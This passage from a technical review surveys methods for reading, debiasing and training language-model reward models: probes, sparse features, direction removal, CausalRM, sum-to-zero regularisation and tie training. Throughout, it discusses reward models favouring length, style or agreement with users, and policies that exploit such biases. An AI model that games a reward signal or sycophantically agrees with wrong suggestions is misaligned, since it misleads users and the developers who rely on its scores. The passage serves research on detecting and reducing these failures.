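s_k = 1 + 4σ(w_k·z + b_k)

The final score is the average of the five. Two other language models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash, produced the probes' training labels by grading both responses in 9,400 preference pairs on each dimension.

Wang and colleagues then removed one part of the design at a time. The table shows the results averaged over both model sizes and four benchmarks.

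| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full model | 67.04% |
| Last layer only | 66.53% |
| End token only | 66.50% |
| One probe for the average of the five grades | 66.42% |
| Full readout, but no reward training before the probes | 65.34% |
| Token average only | 64.91% |
| Ordinary scalar reward model | 61.86% |

The full model beats the ordinary scalar model by 5.2 points, but most of this gain probably doesn't come from the readout. The scalar model learned only from preference pairs, whereas all the other versions also learned from the new grades. Using only the last layer lowered performance by 0.51 points, and using only the end token lowered it by 0.54. If these losses add up, a probe on the ordinary final hidden state would score about 66.0%, and the new grades and different training method would account for the remaining gain of roughly 4 points. Wang and colleagues did not test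 that combination, which would best separate the effect of the readout from that of the training.

Probes on the original Qwen3 networks, which had no reward training, support this reading. They were fitted to 9,400 graded pairs and scored 3.5 points higher than scalar models trained on ten times as many preference pairs.

The half-point losses are also small for these benchmarks. About twelve more correct answers among JudgeBench's 620 pairs would raise one model's four-benchmark average by half a point. Still, both losses appeared at both model sizes, so a small real benefit is plausible. The test may also underestimate what other layers and tokens can offer, because the earlier reward training had already led the network to put useful information where the scalar head would read it.

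The table has no separate results for safety. RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench both include safety cases, but the table combines those results with results from mathematics, coding and other tasks. None of the five graded dimensions concerns harm.

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for combining the end token with the average. Let E be the end-token features, M the averaged features and Y the grade to predict. Then

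I(Y; E, M) − I(Y; E) = I(Y; M | E)

where I(Y; E) is the mutual information, or how much knowing E reduces uncertainty about Y. The right-hand side is what M adds once E is known. It can't be negative, and it is zero if M has nothing new to add.

Suppose one group of responses contains a dangerous instruction in the middle and another group doesn't. If the end-token states are identical across the groups but the average differs, the average adds useful information. If the end-token states already differ, the average may add nothing. The equation describes both cases, so only experiments can show which one applies.

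### Presentation still lowers the score more than errors do

The same paper tested how the scores change when a response is made worse. DeepSeek-4.1-flash made five versions of each of 200 good responses, each worse on a single dimension, and people checked the edits. The table shows how far the 4B model's scores fell. The last column is the average fall over all five probes.

| Edit reduces | Fall in the matching score | Fall in the accuracy score | Fall in the final score (calculated) |
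|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Compliance | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Clarity | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Coverage | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Fidelity | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Each edit lowered the matching score most, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the probes measure different qualities. The accuracy results are less favourable, because making a response less clear lowered its accuracy score four times as much as adding factual errors did. It also lowered the final score about seven times as much.

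The edits may not have been equally severe, since a badly garbled response can also obscure its facts, and a single wrong date changes few words. But these scores come from six layers and every answer token, so reading more hidden states evidently doesn't stop a reward model's scores from depending strongly on presentation. The teachers' grades may also depend strongly on presentation, in which case the probes learned this from them.

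### Scoring from sparse features

Sparse autoencoders, which SAFER used to analyse a finished reward model, can also become part of the scoring process. In SARM, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, cut a language model in half and discarded the upper layers. They attached a sparse autoencoder's encoder to the middle layer, having trained it on the last tokens of 50 million text sequences. The score is a weighted sum of the feature activations z_i at the response's final token:

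r = Σ w_i × z_i

Reward training changes the lower layers and the weights w_i but keeps the encoder fixed, so the features are supposed to keep their meanings, and each w_i shows whether its feature raises or lowers the score.

The table gives results on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 is an ordinary scalar model that keeps all its layers, and SARM trains on the Skywork team's preference data.

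| Model | Overall | Safety | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | 71.8% | 94.2% | 69.7% |
| SARM, from half of an 8B model | 73.6% | 91.3% | 68.5% |
| SARM, encoder trained on all tokens | 71.5% | 92.9% | 68.0% |
| SARM, random encoder | 68.4% | 88.9% | 65.7% |

SARM's overall score is higher than Skywork's, but its safety and factuality scores are lower. About two thirds of the overall advantage comes from one category, which tests whether a model treats equally valid answers consistently. The random encoder's lower scores show that the pretrained features help. Zhang and colleagues did not test an ordinary scalar head on the same middle layer, so we can't tell how much the sparse features improve on one.

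The weights show which features raise or lower the score. A feature that GPT-4o labelled "harmful actions and advice" has a negative weight and responds to texts about stealing credit cards and deleting evidence. This suggests that SARM penalises harmful content rather than only rewarding refusals. But a feature labelled "ethical considerations" has a positive weight, and one of its example texts only invites further questions. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), the extended version of the paper, lists another positive feature, "guidance and support", which responds to similar polite closings. Both labels make surface phrases sound more meaningful than they are.

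Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of the feature most associated with safe responses. Scores rose for the chosen responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for other responses. This shows that developers can adjust one feature without disturbing the rest. However, like SAFER's features, this one may represent refusal wording as well as harmlessness.

### Frozen hidden states and 1,000 preference pairs

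Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, left the language model unchanged and used the last token's hidden state h from one intermediate layer. They took candidate features from an existing sparse autoencoder and compared how often each was active in preferred and in rejected responses. They kept the 128 features with the largest difference towards preferred responses and the 128 with the largest difference towards rejected ones. Each feature has a direction d_i in the space of hidden states, and SparseRM feeds the 256 dot products h·d_i to a small network, with about 130,000 parameters, that outputs the score.

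With 1,000 training pairs per dataset and Gemma-2-9B, a chatbot from Google, the method reached the following accuracies:

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot products with selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Dot products with random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Feature activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| The complete hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

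Random directions worked almost as well as selected ones, particularly on SafeRLHF. The information that separates safe from unsafe responses in this dataset must therefore be easy to recover from the last token, even when the language model has had no reward training. The results don't show whether the small network uses harm, refusal wording or length, because the test pairs come from the same datasets as the training pairs.

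The complete hidden state gave slightly higher accuracy than the selected directions, so the sparse features did not recover anything missing from it. Liu and colleagues nevertheless found that training with SparseRM produced a better policy, which preferred the safer response in 79.9% of SafeRLHF test pairs, compared with 78.7% for the policy trained with the complete hidden state. They attribute this to the sparse directions changing less between the training data and the policy's own responses. The explanation is plausible, but a difference of 1.2 points on 1,000 test pairs could easily be chance.

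### How early safety becomes readable

The extended SARM paper tested several depths with Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. Each row in the table is a separate reward model that keeps only the layers up to that row's depth.

| Layers kept | Safety | Factuality | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 43.8% | 37.3% | 46.7% | 36.2% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 49.9% | 49.2% | 53.6% |
| 14 | 84.9% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 62.5% |
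| 21 | 87.3% | 58.6% | 62.8% | 64.2% |
| 28 | 85.5% | 57.7% | 61.2% | 62.9% |

Safety accuracy was slightly higher at layer 21 than at layer 28, but this is weak evidence that the last layers lose information. Changing the autoencoder's size and sparsity at layer 14 made safety accuracy range from 84.2% to 88.8%. That spread is larger than the difference in accuracy between layers 14 and 28.

The early rise is much clearer. With only 10 layers, safety accuracy was within 5 points of its maximum, while factuality was about 9 points short and mathematics about 14. This is compatible with the late crystallisation depths that Nadaf found for Skywork using a reward direction fitted only to the last layer.

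Being able to read safety early doesn't guarantee a useful score. Deng and colleagues plotted the hidden states of safe and unsafe responses and found differences in many layers of Llama-2-7B and clearer ones in Llama-2-13B, but selection barely reduced toxicity for the 13B model. Safety may also appear early in SARM because a refusal is easy to recognise from its wording, while checking a fact or a calculation takes more processing.

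## Removing a style direction from a trained reward model

Developers can also leave the scalar head unchanged and edit the final hidden state before it reaches the head. Fein and colleagues estimated the direction in which a surface feature shifts the hidden state in five reward models, then removed the component along that direction from each response's hidden state. The method needs no retraining and, for most datasets, only about 500 examples.

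### Finding the direction and deleting it

For length, the examples are correct solutions to the same problems in a verbose version, with hidden states h⁺, and a concise one, with hidden states h⁻. As in Nadaf's test for verbosity, the direction p is the scaled difference between their averages:

p = (mean h⁺ − mean h⁻) / |mean h⁺ − mean h⁻|

The edit then subtracts the part of each hidden state that lies along p:

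h′ = h − α(p·h)p

With α = 1, nothing remains along p. A smaller α removes only part of the component, and a larger one reverses it.

Suppose h has one coordinate for length and one for safety, and the reward direction is (0.5, 1). A short safe answer at (1, 3) scores 0.5 + 3 = 3.5, while a long unsafe one at (5, 2) scores 2.5 + 2 = 4.5. If p is (1, 0), the edit sets the length coordinate to zero. The scores become 3 and 2, so the safe answer ranks first.

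With a linear head and α = 1, the edit is equivalent to changing the reward direction:

w·h′ = [w − (p·w)p]·h

In the example, (0.5, 1) becomes (0, 1). The edit adds no information to h, so when it corrects a ranking, the labels or the loss probably caused the error, not the readout.

The edit can also do harm if p captures more than length. Suppose the verbose examples were also somewhat safer, so that p is (0.8, 0.6). The reward direction then becomes (−0.3, 0.4), which penalises length. The short safe answer still beats the long unsafe one, by 0.9 to −0.7. But a short unsafe answer at (1, 2) now beats a long safe one at (5, 3), by 0.5 to −0.3, although the original model ranked that pair correctly.

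### Opposite length biases in older and newer models

To measure length bias, Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve each grade-school math problem in GSM8K 100 times. They kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct solution has been expanded.

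| Reward model | Correct solution concise, before → after edit | Correct solution verbose, before → after edit | Verbose minus concise, before → after (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | +34.2 → +0.8 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | −11.8 → −3.0 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | −13.9 → −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | −25.0 → −6.4 |
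| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | −7.5 → −5.5 |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, performed at about chance when the two solutions had similar lengths, so its 83.7% on verbose solutions mostly reflects a preference for longer text. The four newer models had the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, ranked the correct solution first 81.2% of the time when it was concise but only 56.2% when it was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. Some of the penalty may be justified, because a school mathematics solution of almost 500 words is hard to read and the rewriting may have introduced mistakes. But a wordy correct solution should still score higher than an incorrect one.

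The edit closed most of the gap in four of the five models. In Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. DeBERTa ended up near chance on both versions, because removing a length bias doesn't improve a model's ability to judge mathematics. DeBERTa also computes its score from the first token, so only the four newer models provide evidence about the end token.

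### Hedged answers and answer order

The same method reduced a bias against hedging. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to correct answers in four sets of questions. This lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the edit, hedging changed each model's average accuracy by less than 4 points.

The edited models also scored hedged answers more sensibly. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Skywork-V2-Llama-8B had preferred the direct version of a correct answer to the hedged version at least 98% of the time, whether or not it ranked that answer above the wrong one when both were direct. After the edit, it preferred the direct version 65.4% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 33.7% of the time when it had not.

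Deleting a whole direction can also remove useful information. In another test, the models scored answers labelled with low, medium or high confidence, and Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the label a model preferred and whether it had chosen the correct answer. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-V2-Llama-8B. With α = 0.5, the correlation for Skywork-V2-Llama-8B stayed at 0.35.

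The edit made DeBERTa's accuracy much less dependent on answer order but did not help Skywork-V2-Llama-8B. On multiple-choice questions based on GSM8K, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions of the correct answer fell from 27.7 points to 4.3. Skywork-V2-Llama-8B's standard deviation was 7.6 points before the edit and 7.7 after.

### Results on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-N sampling

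On RewardBench 2, removing the length direction lowered the five models' mean accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues don't consider this drop significant because it is within a 5-point margin, but that margin is generous. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points, while DeBERTa was already near chance, so its accuracy could not fall much further.

Removing the direction lowered DeBERTa's correlation between reward and length on this benchmark from 0.611 to 0.067, although the direction came from mathematics solutions. In the newer models, the correlation started between 0.267 and 0.465 and rose slightly, for example from 0.369 to 0.441 in AllenAI-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues interpret the rise as a reduced penalty on long responses. This is plausible if longer responses on RewardBench 2 tend to be better, but the correlations alone can't show it. A model that penalises wordy mathematics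 might still overrate long chat responses, and the edit would then make that bias worse.

Fein and colleagues report only overall accuracy on RewardBench 2, which includes safety prompts. Most of their other tests use questions with checkable answers. Their results therefore don't show whether the edit would stop a long unsafe answer from outscoring a short safe one, as it does in the worked example.

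They also tested best-of-N sampling, with 64 responses per prompt from a small Llama model. Because the best length direction depends on the data, they estimated a new one for AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, from the longest and shortest responses to 293 prompts. On 512 other prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. After adjusting for length, the edited version's choices beat the original's 51.5% to 54.4% of the time for four models. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the edited version's choices won only 46.2% of the time, even though its correlation had also moved closer to zero.

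On GSM8K, the average accuracy of the chosen solutions rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, compared with 61.2% for the earlier length calibration by Huang and colleagues. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. Because this test only selects among finished responses, it doesn't measure whether a policy trained on the edited score would exploit another bias instead, as Lamparth and colleagues found with a length penalty.

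### Why agreement with the user resisted the edit

Reward models often score an answer higher when it agrees with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models then preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. To remove this bias, they estimated a direction from answers that agreed or disagreed with the user. The table shows the results on BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

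| Reward model | Follows a wrong suggestion when it knew the answer, before → after | Follows a right suggestion when it did not, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 68.7% → 64.6% | 41.2% → 34.2% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5% → 30.2% | 65.9% → 26.2% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 55.4% → 52.4% | 78.0% → 19.6% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 30.5% → 17.7% | 35.9% → 16.0% |

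The edit made the models less likely to follow both wrong and right suggestions. However, on the GSM8K questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B followed wrong suggestions more often after the edit (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and right ones less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

A likely reason is that agreeing with a correct suggestion and agreeing with a wrong one shift the hidden state in similar ways. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the final hidden states. The classifiers separated verbose from concise solutions with an AUROC of 0.84 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but separated justified from unjustified agreement with only 0.49 to 0.77. Agreement may be easy to read from the hidden state, but whether it is justified depends on whether the answer is right, and no single direction for agreement captures that.

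An earlier experiment had more success with a different kind of agreement. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe to recognise sycophantic answers and subtracted its output S from the reward:

R′ = R − λS

They chose λ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the original reward. A chatbot then wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, after a user had said they liked or disliked the poem. As the number of candidate comments grew, selecting by UltraRM's original score made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion, while selecting by the corrected score made it depend less. The poem test included nothing like a helpful suggestion from the user, so it could not detect the drawback that Fein and colleagues found.

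### Preferences for particular models' styles

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. For each response, they calculated how likely language model m was to produce it and compared this with the median for a panel of other models:

Δs_m = s_m − median of s over the other models

Here s is the response's log-probability per byte. A high Δs_m means the response is unusually typical of model m. Over 4,800 responses, the correlation between Δs_m and the reward had an average strength of only 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the reward model, but some individual correlations were much stronger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation was −0.21 with Skywork-V2-Llama-8B's scores and +0.16 with DeBERTa's.

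These correlations may partly reflect quality, since text that Qwen2.5 assigns high probability may also be better written. Fein and colleagues argue that one linear correction can't remove the bias, because style is mixed with content and its effect changes with the prompt. Their direct evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for agreement. Linear classifiers separated styles with AUROC values of 0.66 to 0.85, and removing one direction lowered these to between 0.53 and 0.62, much as it did for length. They report no reward scores after removing a style direction, so style may be less resistant to linear correction than they suggest.

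### Deleting formatting features in early layers

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, edited the network in much earlier layers. They used GPT-4.1 mini to write 500 responses in Markdown and make plain-text copies with the same wording. They ran both versions through a reward model and through sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on its base model. They looked for features that were consistently more active for the Markdown version and selected the top ten from the first ten layers. Most of the strongest candidates were in layers 1 to 3, including one that responds to the double asterisks that mark bold type.

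When the reward model scores a response, the method encodes the hidden states as sparse features, sets the selected features to zero and decodes the result. It does not edit special tokens, including the end token, so the end token is affected only through attention to the edited tokens in later layers.

The table shows averages over six reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B, calculated from the published RM-Bench results.

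| Edit | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% | 69.5% | 92.1% |
| Delete ten sparse features | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% | 69.9% | 91.3% |
| Subtract the average difference | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% | 51.5% | 55.4% |

The edit raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 7.3 points. Accuracy fell on easy comparisons, but much of that loss is intended, because formatting favours the correct response there. The drop of about one point on normal comparisons is a better measure of the unintended loss, since both responses have the same style. Safety accuracy fell by 0.8 points. The gap between easy and hard comparisons remained close to 30 points, partly because the method targets Markdown while RM-Bench also varies length.

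The last row shows a simpler alternative, which subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain-text hidden states from every response at each edited layer. Accuracy fell close to chance, and Sun and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features.

That conclusion is too strong, because this subtraction differs from the projection that Fein and colleagues used. A projection removes only as much of the direction as a response contains, whereas the subtraction shifts plain text as far as Markdown. This shift probably produces states that the later layers can't process properly. Applying the subtraction to the final hidden state of a model with a linear head would lower every score by the same amount and leave the rankings unchanged.

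The choice of features also matters. When Sun and colleagues selected them using pairs from RM-Bench itself, one Skywork model's hard accuracy rose by 13.2 points instead of 9.2, close to the 14.2 points that *Patterning in Practice* gained for another model by retraining on reweighted data. Features selected for Skywork also worked on other models, but sometimes caused large losses in accuracy elsewhere. In the Tulu 3 reward model, they raised hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3% but lowered easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2% and the overall score from 66.5% to 60.0%.

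The method can also target other features, such as politeness. Adding polite phrases to the incorrect responses in 200 mathematics and code pairs lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Deleting politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

### Holding individual neurons at their typical values

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edited individual neurons. They targeted five surface features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type. With 500 examples from RewardBench, they measured how strongly each neuron's activation at the last token correlated with each feature. They then fixed the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations at their median values, m*, and compared the two responses x₁ and x₂ by

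r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

The aim is to estimate how much the scores would differ if the responses had the same surface features. This works only if the selected neurons carry the features' influence and little else. A neuron can correlate with length without affecting the score, and other neurons can carry the same information.

Shinoda and colleagues applied the method to two reward models, editing 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and 0.085% in FsfairX. The table compares the RM-Bench results with those of a simple penalty of 0.001 per character.

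| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM (2B) | Length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM (2B) | Fixed neurons | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX | Fixed neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

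Fixing neurons caused little loss of accuracy but also removed little bias. It raised accuracy in the hard condition by 1.9 points for GRM and lowered it slightly for FsfairX. The simple length penalty gave both models a higher overall score, but they lost some accuracy in the easy condition.

Shinoda and colleagues then followed Huang and colleagues' procedure to train two chatbots on pairs that the reward models had labelled. Fixing neurons raised the chatbots' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval by 0.4 to 4.4 points and raised their unadjusted win rates in three of four cases. The length penalty raised the length-adjusted win rates by 2.8 to 7.0 points but lowered the unadjusted ones in all four cases.

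Reduced length bias can't explain the gains with FsfairX. In the pairs FsfairX labelled, the preferred response was the longer one 63.2% of the time before the intervention and 63.4% afterwards. With GRM, where the method fixed about eleven times as many neurons, the share fell from 54.9% to 51.7%.

Most of the neurons that correlated with surface features were in early layers, as were the formatting features that Sun and colleagues found. Most of those that correlated with length were in the part of attention that determines which earlier tokens the last token draws on. Length may therefore affect which information from the response reaches the last token, as well as how the scalar head weighs it. Deleting a direction from the final hidden state can't restore information that never reached the last token.

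## Training reward models to ignore style

Correcting style bias during training can do more than editing a finished reward model, because the whole network can still adapt. Developers can change how the network represents a response, how the loss treats the scores, or which preference pairs the model learns from. ODIN and length balancing target one feature that the developer names in advance, but most of the methods below are meant to work without that step.

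### Splitting the hidden state

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) proposes CausalRM, which adds an encoder between the final hidden state h and the scalar head. The encoder turns h into two vectors, z_c and z_nc. z_c is meant to hold the properties that cause people to prefer a response, and z_nc is meant to hold everything else, such as length and stock phrases. The scalar head reads only z_c.

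Training combines five loss terms:

1. The Bradley–Terry loss applies to scores computed from z_c.
2. A bottleneck penalty limits how much information z_c keeps about h.
3. A reconstruction loss measures how well a decoder can rebuild h from z_c and z_nc together. Information that leaves one vector therefore has to go into the other.
4. A second bottleneck penalty applies to z_nc.
5. An adversarial loss trains another head to predict the preference from z_nc alone. The encoder receives this head's gradient with the sign reversed, so it learns to make the prediction fail.

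The adversarial term removes from z_nc anything that predicts the label, which in most preference data includes length. In the worked example in the first section, safety and length predict the label equally well, so this term would push both into z_c. The labels don't identify which of the two is the cause. Only the bottleneck on z_c acts to keep length out, and it acts on safety in the same way.

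The measured results are better than one would expect from this argument. Yang and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B on HH-RLHF and averaged the results of three runs. They compared CausalRM with a standard reward model, GoalRM (which adds a contrastive loss) and InfoRM (which uses a bottleneck without the split).

| Test pairs | Standard | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
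| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 67.4% | 67.5% | 67.9% | 69.4% |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 73.8% | 74.7% | 73.7% | 75.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 57.8% | 59.3% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 58.5% | 63.6% | 61.9% | 66.2% |
| SHP | 54.2% | 53.8% | 50.4% | 53.9% |

The gains over the standard model are small on the two safety sets, at 1.4 and 3.1 percentage points, and larger on TruthfulQA.

To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues grouped correct mathematical solutions by length and calculated the average score in each group. The standard deviation of these averages was only 0.03 for CausalRM, while the other models gave longer solutions clearly lower scores. The test therefore shows that CausalRM avoided penalizing length, but it doesn't show whether CausalRM would avoid favoring length. The standard deviation also depends on the scale of a model's scores, so a model whose scores fall in a narrow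 range would appear less sensitive to length.

The sycophancy test used a fixed opening, "Sure, here is the response:". Yang and colleagues added it to 80% of the chosen responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. If they made these additions independently, then in pairs where only one response had the opening, it was the chosen one 16 times out of 17. In the test data, they added the opening to 30% of both kinds. Accuracy on harmlessness pairs was lower than after training on clean data by 11.7 points for the standard model, 10.4 for GoalRM, 3.9 for InfoRM and 1.4 for CausalRM.

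InfoRM's result suggests that the bottleneck provides most of the protection. The test also gives little evidence about sycophancy in the usual sense, because the opening doesn't agree with any of the user's opinions. It shows that CausalRM relied less on a stock phrase that strongly predicted the label.

Yang and colleagues also trained policies with each reward model, using PPO. On two familiar mathematics benchmarks, the starting model's average accuracy was 66.9%. It rose to 67.8% with the standard reward model, 72.5% with GoalRM and 74.0% with CausalRM, but fell to 48.0% with InfoRM. InfoRM had ranked test pairs almost as accurately as the standard reward model (66.1% against 67.9%), so its ranking accuracy did not predict this drop.

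For dialogue, Qwen3-Max, a language model from Alibaba, compared the policies' answers. On HH-RLHF's harmlessness prompts, the CausalRM policy's answers won 55.9% of comparisons with the standard policy's, lost 13.2% and tied the rest. Against GoalRM's policy, they won 34.6% and lost 21.3%.

### Keeping the scores centred

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, changed the loss instead. Ignoring the constant, we can write the score as

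r = |w| × |h| × cos θ

where |h| is the length, or norm, of the hidden state as a vector and θ is its angle to the reward direction. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as margins grow, and the network can increase a margin by stretching h without improving its direction. Hong and colleagues found that this training spreads the norms excessively. They identify the spread as the main source of over-optimisation, in which a reward model improves on data like its training data but gets worse on unfamiliar prompts and responses.

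Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty that pushes the sum of all scores in a training batch towards zero. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same for scores of 2 and 1 as for 102 and 101, but the penalty differs because the first pair adds 3 to the batch's sum and the second adds 203. Scores of 50 and −50 would add nothing to the sum, but the ordinary loss does little to push the network towards them, because its gradient is almost zero once the margin is large.

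Hong and colleagues tested the penalty in four conditions, combining familiar or new prompts with responses from familiar or new language models. A separate reward model supplied the correct preferences. The penalty improved on the baselines in all four conditions. On RM-Bench, it raised accuracy on complex tasks by more than 5% over the plain Bradley–Terry loss. When they used 8-billion-parameter reward models to train a policy with the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO, the policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 became 40% shorter and its win rate rose by 7%. None of these figures measures safety separately.

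The answers became shorter even though the penalty does not depend on length. One possible explanation is that unusually high scores had often gone to long answers. Another is that regularisation shrank the scores overall. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the penalty for drifting from the starting policy by that constant. Smaller scores would therefore keep the policy closer to its starting point, unless the training software rescales them, and part of the reduction in length could come from this weaker optimisation.

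### Adding pairs of equal quality

The remaining methods change the data. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a model comes to rely on surface features and proposes adding ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ in style. Its theory concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO) with a linear model, which reduces to the same logistic regression as training a scalar head on fixed hidden states.

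While margins are small, the learned weights w satisfy

Σw = 2μ

with the scaling constant set to 1. The vector μ holds the average difference between chosen and rejected responses for each feature. The matrix Σ holds the average products of these differences. For two features, quality and length, scaled so that the diagonal entries of Σ are 1 and the others are ρ, the solution is

w_quality = 2(μ_quality − ρμ_length) / (1 − ρ²)

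w_length = 2(μ_length − ρμ_quality) / (1 − ρ²)

Length can therefore get a weight in two ways. Chosen responses may be longer on average, which Moya and colleagues call mean bias. Length may also correlate with quality, which they call leakage. The table shows the weights for μ_quality = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5. In the last two rows, the data also include ties whose lengths differ as much as those in ordinary pairs.

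| Average length difference | Ties per ordinary pair | Quality weight | Length weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

In the first row, chosen and rejected responses have the same average length, yet the model learns to penalise length. So balancing a dataset for length can create a bias against length if longer responses still tend to be better.

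The second row is an exception to the theorem. Moya and colleagues prove that the length weight is "generically" nonzero if either mean bias or leakage is present, but the two effects cancel completely when labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula and depend only on quality. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a summary of the work for a general audience, states that the problem arises even when the training set contains no misspecified preferences. The equation supports this only if something else departs from the ideal case. For example, the network may represent quality imperfectly, so that length helps predict the part of quality it misses.

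More data of the same kind don't remove a nonzero length weight, because μ and Σ are averages and don't depend on the number of pairs. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) makes the same point and explains why ties help. The two responses in a tie have the same quality, so there is no quality difference for their length difference to correlate with. Choosing the winner at random also makes the average length difference between winner and loser zero. Ties therefore add only to the entry of Σ for length, which penalizes a large length weight. In the table, four ties per ordinary pair reduce the length weight from 0.27 to 0.04 and bring the quality weight close to 0.4.

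Tied pairs differ in little besides style, as did the pairs that led a reward model to prefer bold type. But ties have random labels, so their updates cancel out.

Moya and colleagues compared tie training with ordinary preference training in linear models, neural networks and a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Tie training reduced the language model's reliance on spurious features without lowering its accuracy on familiar data. The language model was a small policy trained directly on preferences, so the result doesn't show how ties would affect a large reward model with a scalar head.

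Building ties also requires a way to recognise equal quality, a difficulty that a reader raised in the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*. If developers build ties with a careful test that closely but not perfectly matches real quality, the ties can teach a model to ignore what impresses only a hasty judge, but they can't correct the test's own errors. The reply to the comment acknowledges this limit.

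### Searching for responses with the wrong score

Developers can also look for a reward model's mistakes and train on them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) presents REFORM, which uses the reward model's own scores to search for responses that the model scores wrongly, then fine-tunes the model on them. REFORM found good responses with low scores more effectively than the methods it was compared with, and bad responses with high scores about as effectively.

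Robustness tests on reward models based on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B measured how much ranking accuracy fell under four kinds of change to the test responses. On average, accuracy fell less for models trained with REFORM than for those trained with the standard method or with RRM, which adds responses written for other prompts to the training data.

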